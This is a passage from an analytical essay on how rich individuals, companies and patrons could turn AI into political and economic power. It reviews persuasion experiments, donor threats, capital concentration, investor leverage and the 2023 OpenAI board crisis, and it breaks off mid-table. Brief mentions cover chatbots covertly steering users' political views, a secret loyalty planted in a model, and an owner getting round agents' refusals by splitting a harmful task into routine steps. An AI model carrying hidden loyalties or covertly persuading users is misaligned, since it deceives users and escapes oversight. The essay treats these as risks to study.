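The hidden persuasion failed mainly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had picked a topic with many natural openings and later added features to create more. When the chatbot did mention it, the remarks were brief and had little effect. People also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it or recommend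 it.

The table compares the size of these effects and how long they lasted. The studies used different questions and scales, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What people experienced | Effect straight afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Campaign contact in general elections | Usually none near election day | None on election day |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot favouring a presidential candidate | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
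| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o arguing about a policy | About 10 points | 36–42 per cent left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Newer models arguing about a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation about basic income | 21 points | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Not measured separately | 1 point at the end |

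Real campaigns face two problems that most AI experiments avoid. Few people choose to have long political conversations with an AI, and opponents will try to win back anyone it persuades. In late September 2026, elections or voting came up in only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The people who raise politics may also have the firmest views.

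A billionaire could try to solve the first problem by paying people to talk, as the researchers did. Paying $5 each to 2 million people in an electorate of 11 million would cost $10 million. If each conversation raised support for a candidate by 2.5 points, and this translated directly into votes, the candidate's share would rise by less than half a point. If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, the rise would be about 0.15 points. That could decide a very close race, and $10 million is a twentieth of the $200 million Musk spent in Texas. But opponents could make the same offer, and payments to voters would attract reporters and lawsuits.

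Legislators' aides might be a better audience than voters because reading and discussing policy is their job, but none of these experiments tested aides. If AI's advantage comes from supplying a lot of information quickly, it could help a lobbyist whose opponent is slower to answer. However, an aide has more opportunity than a survey participant to check the claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper also raises the possibility that if both sides in a contest use the best AI, power may pass to the companies that supply it, since they can decide which positions their models argue for. An outsider who relied on purchased access could lose an advantage just before a vote. Results from the small model in the 2025 experiments suggest that this danger is limited for persuasion, as long as outsiders can train and run good enough models themselves.

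### Threats and control of the agenda

A donor can influence legislators without winning many elections, or even spending much. Sledge describes how Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, raised a huge sum and spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It punished candidates who opposed the regulations it wanted and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future followed this model.

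A donor with $50 million could threaten to fund a challenger against any of 50 legislators who votes for a bill. If each challenger costs $10 million, the donor can afford only five, but won't have to fund any if all 50 legislators give in. Each legislator might estimate a 10 per cent chance of being targeted and, if targeted, a 20 per cent chance of losing their seat. Voting for the bill would then lower their chance of staying in office by two percentage points. A legislator who cares deeply about the bill may accept that risk, but one who is indifferent probably won't.

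A donor's threat to fund a challenger is most credible in primaries, where Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion can work. A senator in a safe seat may have little to fear from the other party but could still lose to a well-funded rival in their own. AI agents could make these threats more precise by following every vote and amendment, searching for possible challengers and preparing material against each legislator. They would do less to make the threats believable, since that depends on whether the legislator expects the donor to pay.

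Musk has used this tactic with mixed results. In December 2024, before he held any government post, he attacked a bipartisan bill to keep the government funded and said that anyone who voted for it deserved to lose their seat. Republican leaders dropped the bill the same day, and Congress passed a shorter one that week. Trump had also publicly opposed the original bill, so Musk may not have been decisive. In mid-2025 he made a similar threat against Republicans who supported Trump's tax and spending bill. This time Trump opposed him, and nearly all Republican legislators voted for the bill, apparently because they feared the president more than the party's largest donor.

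Agenda-setting is harder to observe than a threat or an election. If a committee chair decides not to hold a hearing because a donor would object, there is no vote to record. Cheap AI labour could help donors by producing draft laws, research and objections before anyone else has studied an issue. This advantage would be greatest on technical matters that few voters follow, such as procurement rules or tax definitions. A donor might make a lot of money from such rules while having no say over the police or the army.

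### Influence that needs renewing

The very richest can afford to try again. Cameron calls Musk a "near-trillionaire", so $445 million was about 0.04 per cent of his fortune, equivalent to $45 for someone with $100,000. He could spend that much at every election for the rest of his life, and automation might increase his fortune faster than he could donate it to politicians.

But each payment buys only a chance of influence, for a limited time. House members face voters every two years, and the donor then has to pay again. Politicians who win may find a different donor or decide that they no longer need one. Rivals can also spend money in response. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, spent $16.5 million backing Talarico, less than a tenth of what Musk spent on the other side. A donor who must keep winning the cooperation of elected officials does not dominate them, because the officials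 and voters can still refuse.

An outsider could make temporary influence last by using it to weaken or replace those who could refuse their demands. A friendly legislature might redraw electoral districts, weaken the agencies that enforce campaign law or make it harder for opponents to vote. Federal judges serve for life, so a donor who helps a party control the Senate for two years could affect court rulings for thirty years. But once appointed, those judges would have no further need of the donor's money and could rule against the donor's interests.

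## Ownership and company power when labour is automated

If AI takes over most paid work, income will shift from wages to owners of capital, many of whom have never trained an AI model. Their fortunes can grow for decades without a public vote, whereas donors have to keep spending to maintain political influence. Owners could therefore gain power slowly without conspiring to do so.

### Why owners' share of income could rise

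The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners as profit, interest and rent, rather than to workers as pay. It has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). It did not keep climbing, they argue, because capital needs labour. For example, a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. As owners accumulate capital, each unit earns less, and wages rise because workers have more equipment.

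Suppose owners have $100 billion of machines that earn 10 per cent a year, or $10 billion, and then double the number of machines. If the return falls to 4 per cent, their income drops to $8 billion, but if it falls only to 8 per cent, their income rises to $16 billion. The outcome depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines. Accumulating capital raises the share of income that goes to owners of capital if the elasticity is above 1, and lowers that share if it is below 1.

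Most estimates are below 1, which is why many economists rejected Thomas Piketty's argument, in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel agree that Piketty was wrong about the past. But if AI and robots could do every job, owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners. Few people own much of the capital that would earn this income. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent.

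Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the capital share could rise a long way without approaching 100 per cent. It might stop at 70 per cent because land became scarce, or because customers valued the trillionth chip less than the first. Fast progress also makes equipment obsolete sooner, and people stop investing once returns no longer cover the cost of replacing it. However, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. Either result would be a large gain for an outsider who owns a lot of capital.

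AI developers would not necessarily get most of the gains from automation. Trammell and Patel point out that the railways did more for people who bought and sold goods than for the railways' owners, and a manufacturer or retailer might benefit from cheap AI in the same way. Landowners and mining companies may gain less than they hope, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income and there is little sign of that share rising.

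### How fast one fortune could pull ahead

A higher capital share makes owners richer as a group. For one fortune to dominate, it has to outgrow the others:

next year's share = this year's share × (1 + net return) ÷ (1 + growth of total wealth)

The net return is the return left after tax, spending and gifts. The world's households own roughly $500 trillion, so a fortune of $500 billion, about half of Elon Musk's, is 0.1 per cent of the total. The table shows how long such a fortune would take to reach 10 per cent.

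| Net return on the fortune | Growth of total wealth | Years from 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 486 |
| 10.2% | 6.2% | 125 |
| 15% | 5% | 51 |
| 40% | 10% | 19 |

The second row uses figures from Piketty's book. Between 1980 and 2010, Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 per cent a year on their endowments after inflation, while American universities with less than $100 million earned 6.2 per cent. Even with that gap, which separates some of the world's best investors from some of the smallest funds, a fortune would take more than a century to become dominant.

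Larger gaps are hard to sustain because other investors copy whatever works. They buy the same assets, which raises the price and lowers the return, and AI would help them do this faster. Trammell and Patel expect that AI will eventually give equally good investment advice to everyone with the same budget for it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, if everybody earns the same return, fortunes grow, perhaps spectacularly, but each person's share of the total stays the same.

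Bigger fortunes can afford more advice. Research that costs $10 million a year takes 10 per cent of a $100 million fortune but only 0.01 per cent of a $100 billion one. The rich can also invest in private companies that ordinary savers cannot buy into, and these companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by 2025. Both advantages mostly favour billionaires over everyone else and do much less to favour one billionaire over another, because billionaires can all hire the same advisers and invest in the same companies.

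To stay 10 or 30 points ahead for decades, an investor would probably need something that other billionaires could not buy, such as sole use of a much better model, which a developer might have. An outsider could own part of a developer, but would share the profits with its other owners. The lead would also be harder to keep as the fortune grew. In the 40 per cent case, once the fortune is a tenth of all wealth, everyone else's wealth can grow by only 6.7 per cent a year if the total is to grow by 10. They would still own nine-tenths of all wealth, and would have good reason to compete harder or change the law.

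New fortunes also overtake old ones. Much of each year's growth comes from small, fast-growing private firms, and a lot of the profit goes to founders and early employees rather than to people who were already rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because the AI's owners would then collect the founders' share. Until then, a family that made its money in supermarkets is more likely to lose ground to the founders of AI companies than to overtake them.

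Spending also slows a fortune's growth. An outsider who spent 3 per cent of their wealth each year on AI workers, as in the earlier example of a $10 billion budget, would need 76 years instead of 51 in the 15 per cent case. Heirs may squander the money, although Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that prevent this. Owners may also give it away. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* urges people who expect AI to make them rich to be remembered for generosity rather than for the size of their holdings. Some will follow this advice, but the largest fortunes will tend to belong to people who keep their money.

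### Taxing large fortunes

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In the 15 per cent case, an annual 5 per cent tax on the fortune would lengthen the climb from 51 years to 116, and a tax of about 8.7 per cent would stop it.

Such a tax is hard to collect because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if the return were 5 per cent, and after a year if it were 100 per cent. Albrecht adds that taxing capital hurts people while they still work for a living, because lower investment means lower wages.

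In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a wealth tax, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent in the Associated Press count. It would have charged the state's billionaires a one-time tax of 5 per cent on most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). The health workers' union behind it expected to raise $100 billion, mainly for healthcare. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The opponents' spending was equal to less than 0.4 per cent of the $100 billion the union expected to raise.

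Voters also passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property such as shares, business interests and intellectual property, but not real estate. With about 96 per cent of ballots counted, it had just over 51 per cent of the vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. Certified results are due by 11 December. Billionaires provided $159 million for the measure, and Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) note in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that it also rules out a better-designed wealth tax that some Democratic leaders might have supported. The union plans to try again in 2028, but would now face a constitutional ban.

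This is a better result for wealthy donors than anything Musk's spending achieved in the same election. It fits the evidence that campaigns persuade people more easily on ballot measures. But the donors had help from California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and its largest teachers' union, who also opposed Proposition 40, and opponents warned that it would drive rich people out of the state. On the same day, however, voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026).

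The defeated tax would have done little to stop a fortune from growing, since a single 5 per cent charge would delay the 15 per cent case by about seven months. The ban matters more because it could block annual taxes that would significantly slow that growth. It applies only to California's own taxes, so Congress could still try to tax wealth if the Supreme Court let it.

### What companies have gained so far

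Most companies outside the AI industry have gained little from AI so far. In early 2026 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that chatbots saved workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about 3 per cent of their time, with no measurable effect on pay or hours. Both studies mostly reflect models that are now out of date.

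Some firms have changed much more. Klarna, a Swedish bank that lends to online shoppers, said in November 2025 that its workforce had shrunk from 5,527 to 2,907 in three years, mainly because it did not replace people who left. Its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's models, was doing the work of 853 customer service staff. Revenue more than doubled in those three years, though Klarna was growing anyway, so AI did not cause all of that increase. Earlier in 2025, its chief executive had admitted that cost-cutting had harmed the quality of service and had started recruiting people again.

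Even with large savings on wages, a company would still be small compared with a state. Walmart makes a profit of around $20 billion a year. If it cut $50 billion from its wage bill and kept all the savings, its profit would rise to about $70 billion before extra tax, less than 1.5 per cent of what the American federal government collects. It probably could not keep them all, because rival retailers would make similar savings and use them to lower prices.

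### How automation removes internal resistance

The political effect of automation inside a company could be larger than the financial one. Today, if the controlling owner of a bank wanted to close the accounts of people who donate to an opposition party, analysts would have to compile the list, programmers change the systems, compliance officers approve a false reason, and call-centre staff repeat it to angry customers. Any of them could refuse or call a journalist. In 2013, for example, Wells Fargo employees told the Los Angeles Times about the sales pressure that had led staff to open accounts without customers' permission.

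80,000 Hours thinks companies may automate entry-level office jobs first and become top-heavy, with many managers overseeing AI agents. The bank would first replace its call-centre staff, who are the people most likely to notice a pattern in the complaints. The owner would still need managers who could see what the agents were doing. Replacing programmers and compliance analysts would remove most of the people who might see the list itself. If agents later became reliable enough to work without much supervision, the owner could replace the managers too, leaving a few executives and lawyers whom the owner had chosen.

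Suppose 1,000 employees know about the plan and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 63 per cent. With 50 employees, it is 5 per cent. The real drop might be smaller, because the remaining 50 would know more and have better evidence, or larger, because the owner could select them for loyalty.

The owner could get around the AI agents' refusals by giving them routine tasks, such as matching two lists of names and closing the accounts on a third list. A bank has to keep records, and automated work tends to leave more of them than informal conversation does. Investigators could read the agents' logs if they had a reason to ask for them. Without a whistleblower, that reason would have to come from customers comparing their experiences or from an auditor.

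### What still constrains an automated company

Shareholders can oppose a company's political project without help from its employees. They can sell their shares, sue or replace the board, and they have a reason to do so if the project loses money. This check is weak where one person or family controls most of the votes.

Company law still gives courts somebody to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. The paper proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own, so that every action could be traced to an owner. An owner who had dismissed everyone else would find it hard to blame a subordinate. Regulators have even more power over a bank, because they can withdraw its licence.

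Competition law limits how much of an industry one company can buy or control. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies, but only after it had dominated the oil business for about three decades. Because the law is aimed at market power, it would do little to stop a company with a modest market share from using its profits for politics.

Dependence on an AI supplier is a new constraint. The supplier can cut off the bank, as it can any customer, or raise its price. If AI saves the bank $1 billion a year and only one developer's model can do the work, that developer could charge most of that saving. The bank would keep more of it if there were several suppliers or a good enough open-weight model. A company that wanted to act against its supplier's wishes would need to prepare an alternative before it dismissed its staff.

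### The powers of the East India Company

The English East India Company, a private company, began in 1600 as a group of London merchants and ended up ruling much of India. In the mid-eighteenth century, its head office had only about 35 permanent employees. Its power came partly from commercial success, but its most important powers came from states.

| Power | Source | A company today |
|---|---|---|
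| Monopoly on English trade with Asia | Royal charter, 1600 | Competition law restricts monopolies |
| Keeping forts and making war on non-Christian rulers | Royal charter, 1661 | Reserved to states |
| Judging people in its settlements | Royal charter, 1661 | Private arbitration, if the parties agree |
| Minting coins in Bombay | Royal grant, 1670s | Can issue digital tokens, but not legal tender |
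| Collecting Bengal's taxes | Mughal emperor, 1765 | Reserved to states, though firms may process payments |

The right to keep soldiers allowed the Company to intervene in Bengal's politics. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 of its troops defeated a far larger army, mainly because the Company had conspired with one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, and with local bankers. The Company then made Mir Jafar ruler. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century the Company had around 200,000 troops, most of them Indian.

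AI could replace the East India Company's clerks, but finding clerks was never the difficult part of gaining its power. A modern retailer with excellent AI and no right to tax or keep an army would resemble the Company before the Battle of Plassey, but without forts or a monopoly.

The British state also took these powers back, but a company with state powers can do a great deal of harm before the state recovers them. When the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, Parliament lent it money and began to supervise it. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. In 1858, after many of the Company's soldiers had rebelled, Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown. This was 85 years after supervision began, and people in Bengal had no vote on any of it.

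### From wealth to rule

Most of a modern fortune consists of legal claims. A billionaire owns shares because a register lists him as the owner and courts and police will enforce that record, so his ownership depends on the state continuing to uphold it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the government arrested him in 2003. His money could not stop the government from breaking up his oil company, Yukos, and a state-owned firm took most of the company.

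The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection to Trammell and Patel, in *Dos Capital*, is that it is unwise to assume governments, or the AI systems themselves, will respect property on such a scale. If voters keep control while wealth becomes extremely unequal, he expects heavy taxes or confiscation. If they lose control, whoever takes it will decide who owns what. In either case, the largest fortune would be safe only with the consent of whoever controls the state. California shows that voters may be slower to take a billionaire's money than Mowshowitz expects, but they still have the power to do so.

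Wealthy people could still use their money to capture the state that protects it. Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not try to tilt elections, buy pardons or take over the news media, and now says that some do. If automation left a few owners paying most of a country's taxes, they would gain leverage because the government would depend on that revenue. The government would have leverage too, because factories, mines and data centres are hard to move, just as Khodorkovsky could not take his oil fields out of Russia.

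An owner might do better in a small country that needed the investment. Trammell and Patel suggest that a country which attracted most of the world's mobile capital could outgrow the rest and become strong enough to defy sanctions. Its largest investor might then be able to choose its ministers and write its tax laws. To rule the country, the investor would also need the police and army to obey, because they could otherwise seize the robot factories for the president or themselves.

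## Backing insiders at AI developers

An outsider without an army or a frontier model can try to win over the people who control such a model. AI developers need enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity, which a patron can supply.

### What each side offers

Most obviously, a patron can bring capital. In March 2026 OpenAI secured $122 billion, the largest funding round in its history, mainly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). A patron can also supply computing power or the electricity to run it. In May 2025 G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the emirate's ruling family, agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre there for OpenAI to operate. Someone with friends in government could help a developer get export licences, or shield it from the sort of pressure the Pentagon put on Anthropic. The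 owner of a social network or television channel can offer good publicity.

In return, an insider can give the patron early access to new models. The insider might also let the patron influence a model's rules, such as which political requests it refuses. At the extreme, the insider could give a model a secret loyalty to the patron.

Most deals between investors and developers are lawful and have nothing to do with seizing power. Profit is reason enough to invest. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In a lawful deal, the company receives the money, its board approves the terms, and the investor gets shares or services in return. A deal is corrupt if an insider gives the investor something that belongs to the company or its users and has to hide this from the board.

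Early access to AI models can be part of a public deal or a secret one. Microsoft and OpenAI publicly announced their October 2025 agreement, which lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032. A chief executive who secretly gave a political donor access to an unreleased model before an election would be misusing company property, even if the donor only used it to write speeches.

Money may be the least tempting thing a patron could offer a developer's leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, revealed in court that his stake in the company is worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Another billion would hardly change his life, so a patron would do better to offer something he cannot easily buy, such as political protection or a gigawatt of electricity. A junior researcher would be cheaper to bribe but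 would have to get any change to the model past colleagues.

### How funders gain leverage

An investor's formal power usually comes from votes and board seats. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and see internal documents, so even one seat gives an investor a lot of information. Some investors settle for an observer, who attends board meetings but can't vote.

Conditions on funding can have more effect than a board seat. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, about half of which depended on OpenAI restructuring its business by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. But it could not simply give investors the structure they preferred, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had objected to an earlier plan to end the non-profit parent's control of the company.

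Suppliers can combine several kinds of leverage. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help it pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as deliveries of its chips reached agreed milestones. Such a supplier could delay a delivery or refuse a loan to get its way, though Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

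A funder has more leverage the more a developer needs the next payment. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its stock market listing in November and the share sale alongside it. Its contractual commitments for the 12 months from the end of September come to $70.7 billion, so no single funder could cause it to collapse within the year by withholding money. OpenAI is more exposed because it has about $1.2 trillion of infrastructure obligations. PitchBook (2026) expects its committed spending on computing to rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, more than its projected revenue. OpenAI will therefore have to keep raising money, and investors can ask for something in return each time.

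A large stake can also make the investor dependent on the developer. SoftBank took out a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from around 20 banks to help fund its investment in OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). Its shares fell by as much as 16.58 per cent on 20 November during a wider fall in technology stocks, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). If SoftBank threatened to damage OpenAI, it would be threatening a large part of its own value.

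### The main investors' positions

The table lists the main stakes that large technology companies, SoftBank and the Gulf states' investment funds have in three frontier developers. The figures for Anthropic come from its final prospectus.

| Investor | Developer | Stake | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27% in October 2025, probably less now | Can use OpenAI's models until 2032 |
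| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13%, for $64.6 billion | Attached conditions to its 2025 investment |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Bought shares in March 2026 | Supplies chips and cloud services |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, without general votes | Expects over $100 billion in cloud sales over ten years |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, without general votes | Offers $10 billion more, on conditions |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Small, without general votes | Sells it computing power |
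| Gulf state funds | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Minority stakes | Some of their governments can supply land and energy |

Microsoft's position at OpenAI has weakened. It received a 27 per cent stake in the October 2025 restructuring, according to Nolan's *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025). OpenAI has since issued many new shares. If Microsoft had bought none of them, the March round alone would have cut its stake to about 23 per cent, but it bought some. In April 2026 the two companies also loosened their exclusive arrangements, which made it easier for OpenAI to work with Microsoft's rivals. One of those rivals, Amazon, had already linked its investment in OpenAI to two gigawatts of its own Trainium chips, according to Particle.news' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft’s Big Stake*.

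Amazon could own much more of Anthropic by exchanging the notes it still holds for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic went public (Anthropic, 2026). Google is an unusual patron because it is also a frontier developer and competes with Anthropic.

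xAI has had no shareholders of its own since it became part of SpaceX, which was worth $1.25 trillion after the merger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). xAI's earlier backers, including the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, became minority investors in a company that Musk controls. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

In a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that Gulf investors could gain "soft power" through the implicit promise of more money in later rounds. He still favoured seeking Gulf investment because he thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. Such influence is hard to regulate because it needs no vote, contract or explicit request. A developer might avoid offending an investor because it hopes to ask them for more money the next year.

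A private individual can offer far less than these companies and funds. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that valuation, the billionaire who could spend $10 billion a year on AI workers would get 0.8 per cent of OpenAI for one year's spending.

### Structures that limit investors

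OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to separate ownership from control. OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the business but appoints its directors, so Microsoft could not choose the board even though it held a larger stake in October 2025.

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. Ordinary shares have 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and a single special share held by a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders has the other 50.1 per cent. This vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four.

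A billionaire who bought every ordinary share could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Buying Amazon's shares would not change that. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), non-voting shares generally become ordinary shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer would then only join the holders who share the 49.9 per cent.

A patron would have to win over trustees or founders. Anthropic's trust had four trustees and one vacancy when the company filed its final prospectus, and trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, so three of them could decide who joined. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Three corrupt trustees therefore couldn't keep control of Anthropic if the founders and staff found out. The founders would be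 more useful allies, but a patron would need to win over enough of them to control the vote attached to their special share.

These structures protect a developer from its investors much better than they protect the public from the developer's leaders. If the founders wanted to make a deal with a patron, their majority of the general vote would make them harder to remove. The trust could still use its board majority against them, unless the employees sided with the founders.

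### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's investors had no seats on the non-profit board that controlled the company in 2023. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

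The board had the legal right to remove Altman without anyone's approval. But it gave few details of what he had done wrong, and investors began pressing for his return that weekend. Some also wanted to protect an upcoming deal in which the investment firm Thrive Capital would lead a purchase of employees' shares, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Staff stood to lose a lot of money if the deal fell through.

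Late on Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured employees it had jobs for all of them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it.

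Altman was back in charge by Wednesday. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who later testified about the decision at Musk's trial. In March 2024 a law firm conducting a review for the new board concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

Microsoft had power in the crisis because it ran the computers OpenAI depended on, had rights to use OpenAI's technology, and could afford to hire its whole workforce. Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". OpenAI's board had every formal power but could not use it when the company's main supplier and nearly all its employees opposed it.

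It's hard to say how much of this was Microsoft's doing. Its job offers made the employees' threat more believable, although other companies would gladly have hired many of them. If the employees had not supported Altman, Microsoft would have gained two executives, but its partner would have been in chaos. Staff also had their own reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty to him and the value of their shares.

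Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive, but this did not give it control of him. It received an observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership. OpenAI later found other investors and suppliers. A patron may be able to save an insider from dismissal, but an insider with many other supporters need not give the patron much in return.

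### Musk and OpenAI

Musk, Altman, Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They announced that its backers had pledged $1 billion, but Musk gave only $38 million in its first years. Because OpenAI was a non-profit, his donations bought him no shares. Musk's influence came from his role as co-chair, his reputation, and the expectation that he would give more.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would provide, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of its shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, which Altman also wanted. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. They rejected his terms and his proposal to attach OpenAI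 to his car company, Tesla.

Musk left the board in February 2018 and later stopped his donations. Altman testified that this put OpenAI "in a very difficult place". But in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, about 26 times what Musk had given. Musk's main leverage had been the prospect of further donations, and he lost it once OpenAI found a richer funder.

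Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. In February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, which would have given them control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer. Although Musk was one of the richest people in the world, the non-profit had no legal obligation to sell to him.

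The lawsuit went to a three-week trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. In June another judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

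The jury decided only that Musk sued too late, not whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to him. Either way, he had no enforceable rights to what he had paid for, and he got nothing back for his $38 million. Microsoft, by contrast, had contracts that gave it rights to OpenAI's technology and later a share of the company worth more than $200 billion.

Musk had more success when he became a developer himself, and he now also supplies computing capacity to other developers. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements for new capacity with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Musk's SpaceX, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The SpaceX agreement gives Musk some leverage over Anthropic, but Anthropic has three other suppliers, so it is less vulnerable to him than OpenAI was to Microsoft in 2023.

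### Why a patron can't rely on a promise

Musk and OpenAI's leaders fell out over a lawful project, in a country whose courts could hear his complaint. A patron who helped an insider seize power illegally would have no court to turn to. Suppose the patron pays 10 for a 30 per cent chance at a prize worth 100, and the insider promises half of it:

patron's expected gain = chance of success × prize × patron's share − cost

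With a half share, the patron's expected gain is 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 − 10, or 5, so the patron should accept if the insider will keep the promise. But if the insider later hands over only a fifth, the patron can expect to lose 4. The patron breaks even with a one-third share, so if the insider will share either half or nothing, the patron must be at least two-thirds sure of getting half.

| What happens | Patron's expected gain |
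|---|---|
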